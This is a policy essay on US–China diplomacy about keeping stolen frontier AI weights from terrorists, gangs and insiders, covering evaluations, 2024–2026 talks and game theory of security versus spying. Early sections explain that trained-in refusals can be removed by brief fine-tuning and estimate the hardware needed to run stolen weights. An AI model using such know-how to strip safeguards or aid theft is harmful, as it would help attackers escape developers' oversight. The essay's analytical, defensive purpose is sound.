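# US–China Cooperation on Keeping Frontier AI Weights from Terrorists and Rogue Actors

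## What frontier weights are and what a non-state thief could do with them

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time, and companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Each model is stored as a file of numbers called its weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without the company's knowledge. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep frontier models from non-state actors, which are people and groups that don't act for a government, such as terrorists, criminal gangs and lone insiders. The two governments compete over the same technology, and each accuses the other of spying and theft. How much they would gain from cooperating depends partly on what a stolen copy would let these actors do that they cannot already do.

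### Weights and the safeguards around them

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by passing the text so far through many layers of multiplication with stored numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights start out random. In training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, measures the error in each prediction and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Training a frontier model occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The finished weights fit on a few hard disks, and running the model takes a tiny fraction of the training hardware, so a thief who copied the weights could use the model without having to train it.

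Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep their weights closed, so customers send requests over the internet to the developer's computers and receive only the answers. The developer can then control use by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers (smaller models that read the traffic and block certain subjects), logging each account's activity, and banning accounts.

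Most of a frontier model's safeguards sit outside its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with identical weights. Fable 5 is on general release with classifiers that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of vetted partners get Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted. Whoever stole the weights of Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5. A model also runs normally without its classifiers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover its contractors' traffic for eleven months. The model's trained-in refusals do come with the weights, but the holder can remove them with a short round of further training on examples of compliance.

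A thief running stolen weights also escapes the developer's monitoring. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models, including a case in which a scientist used Claude on a grant application for altering the chikungunya virus. The work was to take place at a military research institute and aimed to change how the virus spreads and evades immunity, according to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*. Anthropic could not always tell weapons work from vaccine research in such cases, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* notes, and it chose to block the activity and ban the accounts. If the scientist had been running a stolen copy, Anthropic would not have seen the request.

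### What the thief still needs

To run stolen weights, a thief needs chips with enough fast memory to hold them, software that spreads the calculation across those chips, and engineers who can make the two work together. Free software is available for running open-weight models, but a closed model may have an unpublished design. In that case, the thief must also steal the code that describes how the model's layers fit together, or find people who can reconstruct it.

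The hardware is easier to estimate. Developers seldom disclose the size of closed models, so this estimate uses one trillion parameters, about the size of the larger open-weight models. The memory needed is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one, plus an assumed 20% for intermediate results. The other assumptions are that the thief uses Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory that usually comes in servers of eight, and that each chip rents for $3 per hour.

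| Bits per parameter | Size of weights | With 20% added | H100 servers (chips) | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.0 TB | 2.4 TB | 4 (32) | about $69,000 |
| 8 | 1.0 TB | 1.2 TB | 2 (16) | about $35,000 |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 0.6 TB | 1 (8) | about $17,000 |

Storing each number in fewer bits costs some accuracy, usually little at eight bits and more at four.

A thief with enough memory to hold a model must also be able to run it fast enough to be useful. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10¹² for a trillion parameters. In the hardest network attack that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had simulated by December 2026, the faster of two successful models used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A trillion-parameter model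 would need roughly 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations to process that many tokens. Sixteen H100s working at 30% of their rated eight-bit speed perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about four hours. The true figure would be higher, perhaps days, because the chips must fetch the weights from memory for every new token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required.

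So two rented servers could probably sustain one such attack at a time. Running thousands of agents in parallel, as a developer's data centre can, would take far more chips. For most groups, engineers are likely to be scarcer than hardware.

### Which actors would want weights

*AI risks from non-state actors* is a set of essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue on AI. In it, Chan names individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations as the actors of concern, and fears misuses ranging from cyberattacks and phishing to biological weapons, attack planning and autonomous drones. Qi Haotian, replying from the Chinese side, argues that the danger depends on how much AI adds to what an actor could already do, and on the surrounding conditions. AI-assisted biological design, for example, is most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak and materials cross borders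 easily. Neither author puts figures on skill or money, so what follows about who would want weights is inference. The ability to steal them is a separate matter, for which the research institute RAND has a scale of five attacker classes.

Criminal gangs look like the best fit. They want money, the more skilled ones already earn it by breaking into networks, and the monthly rent in the table is small compared with a large ransom. A private model would let them work without being banned, and they could sell access to it or extort the developer by threatening to publish the weights.

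Terrorist groups vary much more. A cell planning an attack with knives or a vehicle has no use for frontier weights. A group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995, would. Aum had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempt to use anthrax failed, in part because it grew a harmless vaccine strain. With expert advice, it might have caught that error. Groups with Aum's ambition and resources have been rare, but they are the main reason to guard weights against terrorists.

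Unlike both, a lone insider at a developer already has access to the weights or can get it. His motive may be money, a grievance, coercion or a belief that the weights ought to be public. He is unlikely to own sixteen H100s, but he does not need them because he can sell the file or post it online. Publication would be the worst outcome, because every other actor could then get the model without stealing it.

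Hostile small states, especially North Korea, matter here alongside non-state actors because the United States and China may both want to keep weights from them. These states have trained hackers and state budgets, and their poor access to American services and chips gives them more reason than most to want their own copy.

The misuse Anthropic has caught so far involved ordinary accounts. Its September report covered December 2025 to August 2026 and included spyware vendors, politically motivated individuals and state-sponsored propagandists, according to Mint. The Indian Express reports that six cases of work on conventional weapons involved users in China, Russia and Yemen, and that details of the Yemeni activity point to the Houthi movement. An account costs far less than stealing weights, so theft becomes attractive once account bans and classifiers work well enough to hinder misuse.

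### The evidence on cyberattacks

AISI measures offensive skill on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes ten runs on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed three of the ten runs and averaged 22 steps; the next best model averaged 16. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. By May, Mythos Preview had completed six runs in ten on "The Last Ones" and three in ten on "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates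 that the length of cyber task models could finish alone had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the newest models were ahead of that trend.

AISI then built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with endpoint protection, encrypted or signed internal traffic and no deliberately planted way in. The model started with network access but no credentials, and had to recover the password hash of an administrator in the research domain. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429, as Help Net Security reports. (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be a single fast run.)

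The institute listed many caveats. OpenAI's safeguards were off, which makes the result less realistic for ordinary customers' use but is the right condition for assessing theft. The result is weaker, however, because no security team was watching, the testers had switched off one of Windows' main password protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. It also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, and it expects open-weight models of comparable skill during 2027.

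Irregular, a private evaluator, reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets but did not break fully hardened ones. Its average success at evasion was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was barely better at staying hidden even though it had improved at breaking in.

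These results apply fairly directly to criminal gangs, since ransomware crews seek administrator credentials. Terrorist groups want visible damage, and "Cooling Tower" is the only one of these ranges that comes close to testing for that. AISI also did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, so the tests give no figure for how much a modestly skilled group would gain.

### The evidence on biological and chemical weapons

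By contrast, the best controlled experiment found no significant benefit from AI, though it tested older models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with the internet alone or with the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. The models ran without safety classifiers, much as a stolen copy would. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, without instruction or protocols. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) achieved the primary endpoint, which was success at cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The difference was not significant (P = 0.759). In cell culture alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded,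 against 55.3% of the other group, but this difference also fell short of significance (P = 0.059). A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement with AI (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants were mostly undergraduates working alone, whereas a group like Aum would use trained people working together. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, and they didn't have to acquire dangerous material or join the steps into one working process, as a real group would. The trial is decent evidence that the models of 2025 did not turn novices into virologists, but very weak evidence about what a biologist could do with Mythos 5.

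For newer models, the main public evidence is the developers' own judgement. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as CB-1, though it conceded that it was hard to be fully confident. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

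The tests behind the CB-2 judgement gave mixed evidence. In one exercise, six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist beat all three pairs with a specialist, and graders estimated that the plans, produced in 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days unaided. In another, five three-person teams planned a catastrophic biological attack on paper. The teams said the model gave moderate to high help at most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether any of the model's biological designs would work.

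Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, gives the same two verdicts. In between, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) listed a change to the novel-weapons threshold, so the two CB-2 judgements may not be directly comparable. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of a sister model, Mythos 5.1, agreed that that model probably falls below CB-2 but objected that the finding may rest on fewer than ten experts and that no third party had checked it.

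CB-1 is the threshold that matters for most terrorist groups, and Anthropic applies it as a precaution because it cannot rule out the capability. Nobody has shown that such a group can turn a model's advice into a working weapon. The planning teams reported the least help with acquiring and producing the agent, and a thief with a full copy of the weights would still have to do that work in a laboratory.

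## What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed since 2024

When US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in May 2026 of keeping frontier models from non-state actors, the US and Chinese governments had held only one round of official talks on AI, and it had gone badly. They have talked several times since, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but neither has published a protocol on non-state actors.

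### Geneva, Lima and Busan

The first attempt began in November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and authorised talks on AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side, and the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*.

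Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the talks stalled over what to discuss. The Americans wanted to discuss AI systems that escape human control, but the Chinese delegates treated this as an academic worry and turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. The attendees named in the article are American, so a Chinese account might differ.

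Biden and Xi still reached one agreement, affirming in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes the accord more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. But Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a complete ban of that kind unrealistic, according to aisafetychina's summary of his views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Sullivan valued the accord as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. It was also easy to agree on, since each government made a promise about its own forces and neither had to share information or let anyone check compliance.

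Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found little interest. World Journal notes that Trump and Xi listed AI among the fields with good prospects for cooperation when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, but the Geneva dialogue did not resume.

### The protocol of May 2026

Anthropic's Mythos Preview changed the American position. Its ability to break into networks alarmed officials in both capitals, and they quietly explored reviving the emergency line before Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May, according to the Los Angeles Times. On 14 May Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) gives the protocol's purpose as keeping "non-state bad actors from exploiting" the most powerful models. World Journal quotes Bessent, in Chinese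 translation, as wanting to keep such models out of non-state actors' hands.

These two purposes differ, because a gang can exploit a model through an ordinary account without having the weights. Only the second wording clearly describes weight theft. Bessent may not have had this difference in mind. His department was working with the largest American banks to fix weaknesses that Mythos had exposed, and officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use the model to disrupt markets.

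He also told CNBC that there would probably be no talks if China were ahead in AI, and that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the protocol and then "roll those out to the world", Lawder reports. On the same day, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University published an essay that welcomed exchanges on AI safety but ruled out China "being folded passively" into rules defined by the United States alone, according to aisafetychina.

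On 19 May, China confirmed a dialogue but did not mention non-state actors. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the presidents had held a constructive exchange and agreed to open intergovernmental talks so that AI would better serve human progress and the common good. The omission is only weak evidence that Beijing objected to Bessent's aim, because the ministry gave no agenda. Chinese experts had already raised the danger. A week earlier, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had named the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors among the most pressing cross-border risks.

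### New York and the September summit

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but China did not confirm that timetable. On 20 September, eighteen weeks after the summit, he and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, discussed AI and trade with a Chinese team led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng. They met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026).

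By then the American proposal had changed. Bessent said the United States had suggested a notification mechanism that either country could use for incidents or when AI makes a situation a matter of national security. He wanted the two countries to become more transparent and to share a view of common threats. Gândul's *SUA și China pregătesc o „linie directă” pentru gestionarea crizelor* reports that the delegations agreed to keep talking but announced no criteria for a notification and no list of what a warning would contain. Beijing confirmed the dialogue but gave no details of the proposed mechanism.

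Xi then made a state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. On the last day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet, and the Chinese government issued its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI side by side. Each is three sentences long, and they are nearly identical.

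| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | the countries "established" it | the sides agree "on the establishment of" it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
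| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The American version describes the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese version says the two sides have agreed to create it. "By November" would allow a meeting in October, but "in November" would not. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments apparently count an earlier one, presumably the one in New York. Both also say the two sides agreed to establish the channel, so it still has to be set up.

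Trump now calls AI "super intelligence" (SI). According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and kept "AI" in its own text. The difference would matter if American officials ever took "SI" to mean only systems more capable than people, because their version of what was agreed would then not cover the theft of today's weights. That is unlikely for now, since Trump uses both terms for the same technology.

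Neither passage mentions non-state actors, terrorism, theft or a protocol. Xi came closest to the subject at his meeting with Trump on 24 September, when he said that the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI" but did not specify who might misuse it.

Bessent had not dropped his original aim, but he now presented it as something the talks could take up later. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported after the summit that he said future talks could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. This agenda was broader than the May protocol, since weight theft is only one way for such capabilities to spread.

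On 28 September a foreign reporter told Guo that the new mechanism seemed to reflect the narrower American approach, which focuses on AI safety and warnings, more than China's preference for broad multilateral rules. Guo did not dispute this and replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to etnet's *《中美關係》中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通*.

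### November and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also expected them to set up a direct channel so that either could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He did not list non-state actors among the subjects for the dialogue. He warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

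Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He first said this covered "any military decisions", then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Either version would go well beyond the nuclear promise made in Lima. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported a more general statement from Xi, that the countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm a rule for military decisions.

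Trump made a larger claim on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He had resisted new limits until then. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that no details followed about what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

### Whether the original aim survived

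In May, the stated purpose of the protocol was to keep models from non-state actors. By November, neither government mentioned that goal in its account of what they had agreed. The September texts alone don't show that the goal had lost priority, since they are very short and name no particular risk. Bessent's speech of 10 November is stronger evidence, because he listed incident warnings, model testing and human control but not this goal.

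The first two could still serve the original aim. Testing shows which models would be dangerous if stolen, and a warning about a theft would give the other government time to prepare. Human control of military decisions does nothing to stop a criminal gang, but the leaders have come closest to a substantive commitment on that issue, in Lima and, by Bessent's account, again in Shenzhen.

Bessent returned to cyberattacks in his CNBC interview of 20 November. He spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, and called the American lead in AI the best defence against them. He was now using the danger, which in May had been a reason to cooperate with China, as an argument for staying ahead.

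### Whether the channel would cover a stolen model

The published texts do not define an "incident". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that, before the Shenzhen meeting, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term included a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. By 17 November the governments had not publicly answered. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in their statements on who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or how either side should respond.

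Bessent's remarks are the only guide to what the channel covers, and they suggest different answers. In September he spoke of situations that threaten national security because of AI. In November he spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. If an employee of an American developer copied a model's weights and sold them to a gang, the sale might not meet the September description, since no AI system would have done anything yet. It would fit the November description much better because the model is American, so the United States would send the warning. If the gang then used its copy to attack a Chinese bank, both descriptions would apply. News reports give the September remark in translation and the November one in summary, so neither can settle the channel's scope.

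Even the November description leaves a gap, because Bessent described alerts only about a country's own models. Chinese investigators might be the first to find the gang running the stolen model, perhaps before the developer had noticed the loss. Their warning would be the most useful one for stopping further copies, but it would concern a model that isn't China's. The September texts neither forbid nor call for such a warning.

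Bessent told a congressional committee in September that he was "the person who manages the relationship with China on AI", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. His counterpart in New York, He Lifeng, also leads China's side of the trade talks. Diplomats and national security officials had been in charge in Geneva. Economic officials have kept the dialogue going alongside their regular trade meetings, but a warning about stolen weights would need to reach people who can investigate a break-in and trace a copy. Neither government has named those people.

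### The November exchange and the December summit

The promised November exchange took place if the presidents' discussion of AI in Shenzhen counts as one. Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. The September texts may instead have meant a working session between officials, but reports up to 21 November describe none, and the governments had not announced a separate date by the eve of the summit.

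Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The reported agenda is trade, namely the tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and a truce. The truce will expire on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Bessent has said he approaches the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

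## Why each state has an interest in the other's security, and what that interest costs

A gang that stole an AI model's weights in either country could use the model against targets in the other, such as a bank in Shanghai or a hospital in New York. Each government therefore has some reason to want the other country's AI developers to guard their weights well. It also has a reason to want them guarded poorly, because its own spies may depend on the same weaknesses as the thieves. Which reason is stronger depends on how likely a theft is, how much damage would follow, and which country is ahead in AI.

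### The case for common ground

The essays by Chan, Qi and other members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue make the argument most fully. They appeared in January 2026, four months before Bessent spoke of a protocol. Chan writes that both countries want to protect their own infrastructure and public from AI-enabled attacks. He warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious groups look for the least restrictive AI system in either country. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at Tsinghua, calls much the same problem "security arbitrage" and adds that even a deal between the two powers would leave groups free to turn to a third country. That option matters less for theft of frontier weights, because American and Chinese companies hold nearly all of them.

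Zheng's main argument is that the two states would limit what third parties can get and leave each other's AI development alone. Arms control, by contrast, usually requires each side to give up something the other fears. Qi Haotian likewise insists that such cooperation is not a concession to a rival. From the American side, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues for keeping dangerous weights from rogue actors even while states compete.

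Official Chinese statements support the claim that the two countries' fears overlap. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for joint action against misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups. The legal scholar Li Qiang (not the premier) quotes it in *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026), a Chinese-language collection from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) reports that the chair's statement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 repeated the call. Xiao regards misuse by non-state actors as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and thinks the obstacles are more political than technical. So Beijing's failure to mention these groups in the September summit text probably doesn't mean it is indifferent to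 them.

The essays are weaker evidence on weight theft because they discuss misuse in general, and much of that requires only an ordinary user account. Li comes closest, listing unauthorised access to a model's weights among the methods open to non-state actors. The essayists also belong to a dialogue that exists to find common ground, but one of them, Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, doubts that joint measures will be enough unless the major powers act with shared purpose and stop deploying advanced technologies against one another.

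### The weakest link

Economists call something a public good if one party's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out. Safety from terrorists with stolen weights is a public good for the two states. With most public goods the contributions add up, so each party is tempted to leave the contributing to others. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) describes goods for which the total equals the smallest contribution, and compares them to a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. Free riding is then less tempting, because nobody else's effort can make up for a broken link.

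Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out what two self-interested parties would do. Let x₁ and x₂ be their efforts, c₁ the cost to party 1 of each unit of effort, v₁ the value to it of a system that holds, and P the probability that the system holds. Party 1 then chooses x₁ to maximise

v₁ × P(min(x₁, x₂)) − c₁x₁

Party 1 will never exceed party 2's effort, since strengthening the stronger link achieves nothing. It will match that effort only up to the point where another unit would cost more than it is worth. The party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost therefore sets the limit for both. They can also get stuck below that limit, because if each expects the other to do little, neither has a reason to do more. In Varian's model, they can avoid this if one party moves first and the other can see what it has done. The first mover then invests up to the limit, and the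 other matches it.

Each state's safety depends on the other's security. Suppose, for illustration, that each country's laboratories have a 10% chance each year of losing a dangerous model to terrorists, and that the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%. If one state cuts its own risk to 1%, the total falls to 1 − (0.99 × 0.9) = 10.9%. That is a reduction of less than half, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the rival's laboratories. If both states cut their risk to 1%, the total falls to 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 2.0%.

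In this example, unlike in Hirshleifer's chain, one state's effort helps even if the other does nothing. Economists call this a "weaker-link" good. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that countries can design arrangements for such goods that each has reason to keep and that leave them better off than acting separately. Its basic model assumes identical countries, though, and the United States and China are in different positions.

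The 10.9% figure also assumes that thieves keep trying the same laboratories. Terrorists have often changed targets when one became harder to attack. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that after American and other airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, aircraft hijackings dropped sharply while other kinds of hostage-taking rose. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) argues that terrorist networks probe for the government with the weakest defences and send their best team there. If every would-be thief moved to the weaker country's laboratories and had the same chance of success as those already trying, the risk there would rise to 19%, and the other state's investment would not have reduced the total risk.

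Shared weaknesses have a similar effect. Developers in both countries use some of the same software, so one flaw could expose laboratories in both. In the extreme case, any flaw that lets thieves into the better-protected laboratory also lets them into the other, so the total risk of theft equals the risk at the less protected one.

| Yearly chance of at least one leak (illustrative) | Neither state improves | One improves | Both improve |
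|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks, thieves keep to their targets | 19% | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| Thieves all move to the easier target | 19% | 19% | 2.0% |
| Fully shared weaknesses | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The truth probably lies between these rows and depends on the thief. A gang that breaks in over the internet can choose which country's developers to attack, but an employee who would steal weights from an American developer can't easily get a job at a Chinese one instead. Each state's own precautions against insiders therefore do more good than the lower rows suggest.

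A state also gains less from diverting a thief to another country than from diverting a bomber. If the bomber attacks a neighbour instead, the state has escaped that attack, but a thief who steals the neighbour's weights can still use them against the state that turned him away.

### What better security does to spying

Zheng's claim that the two states need not restrain each other runs into difficulty here. If a Chinese developer closes a hole in its network, an American spy may lose access along with the thieves. A state gains from its rival's better security only if

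fall in yearly leak risk × damage to that state from a leak > yearly value of the intelligence it gives up

The damage is an average that includes thieves who fail to run the model or do little with it. The intelligence includes news of the rival's progress and copies of its models. The comparison assumes that the new measures shut out spies completely, so it overstates how much intelligence would be lost wherever spies can still get in.

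Whenever an agency finds a flaw in the other country's laboratories, it must choose between warning the developer and keeping the flaw for its own use. If the agency's own country has already cut its risk to 1%, the rival's improvement lowers the total risk from 10.9% to 2.0% (8.9 percentage points). The warning is then worthwhile only if a leak would cost the agency's country more than eleven times the yearly value of the intelligence. The amounts below are again invented, and every row but the last assumes that the agency's country has already improved its own laboratories.

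| Case | Fall in leak risk (points) | Damage from a leak | Expected yearly saving | Intelligence lost per year | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8.9 | $50bn | $4.5bn | $2bn | +$2.5bn |
| Less damage | 8.9 | $10bn | $0.9bn | $2bn | −$1.1bn |
| Theft less likely (1%, cut to 0.1%) | 0.9 | $50bn | $0.4bn | $2bn | −$1.6bn |
| Rival further ahead | 8.9 | $50bn | $4.5bn | $6bn | −$1.5bn |
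| Rival further ahead, with a more dangerous model | 8.9 | $100bn | $8.9bn | $6bn | +$2.9bn |
| Thieves all move to the easier target | 17.0 | $50bn | $8.5bn | $2bn | +$6.5bn |
| Fully shared weaknesses, own laboratories not yet improved | 0 | $50bn | $0 | $2bn | −$2.0bn |

The answer depends heavily on how likely theft is and how much damage it would do, and nobody has good estimates of either. If the worst outcome were a run of ransomware attacks, a government might reasonably prefer to keep spying. A stolen model that helped terrorists start a pandemic could cost far more than any amount in the table, but the evidence that a model could do this is the weakest. Officials may discount the danger further because spying produces intelligence every week, while a catastrophic leak is only a forecast. Sandler similarly complains that governments seldom look beyond the next election in counter-terrorism.

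When the two countries' laboratories share weaknesses, a state should secure its own laboratories before it gives up intelligence to help its rival. In the last row, the rival's improvement does not reduce the risk because the agency's own country still has the weaker laboratories. Once that country has improved them, the same step by the rival lowers the total risk by nine points.

The size of the lead affects both sides of the comparison. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is positive and measures the strength of the rivalry. The paper uses this formula to explain why competing states neglect safety, but the formula also gives a rough value for spying. If the trailing state steals the leader's model and can use it fully, its capability rises by the gap between them, and the leader's security falls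 by ψ times that gap. A larger lead therefore makes spying more valuable. It can also make a leak more dangerous, since the stolen model would be further beyond anything terrorists could get elsewhere. The table's two "further ahead" rows have different results because the damage doubles in only one of them.

Spying can also reassure a government, a benefit that is harder to measure. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that a project to build superintelligence might provoke military intervention if the rival could not spy on it. A state that shuts out every spy might therefore make its rival more fearful. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that hacking by both sides makes the system more fragile. An agency that keeps quiet about a security flaw leaves it open to any gang that finds it, so spying can also raise the risk of a leak.

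### The leader and the follower

The United States is usually thought to lead, though Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came to the American frontier. Whichever country leads, it will see the bargain differently from the country that trails.

The leader gives up relatively little when the follower improves its security. Its spies would lose sight of the follower's progress, useful techniques and military plans, but copying a weaker model would not raise the leader's capability. The leader may not gain much either. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights, which anyone can download without stealing them. The United States therefore has an interest mainly in the security of Chinese models that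 their developers have not published. Those could still matter a great deal, because a second-best model may be dangerous enough for a terrorist's purposes.

China, as the follower, has more to gain and more to lose from the other state's security than the United States does. American laboratories hold the most dangerous weights, so protecting them better removes more of the risk, but it also closes off the models China would most like to copy. China would therefore need a strong fear of terrorists with American models before it preferred American laboratories to be secure against everyone, including China.

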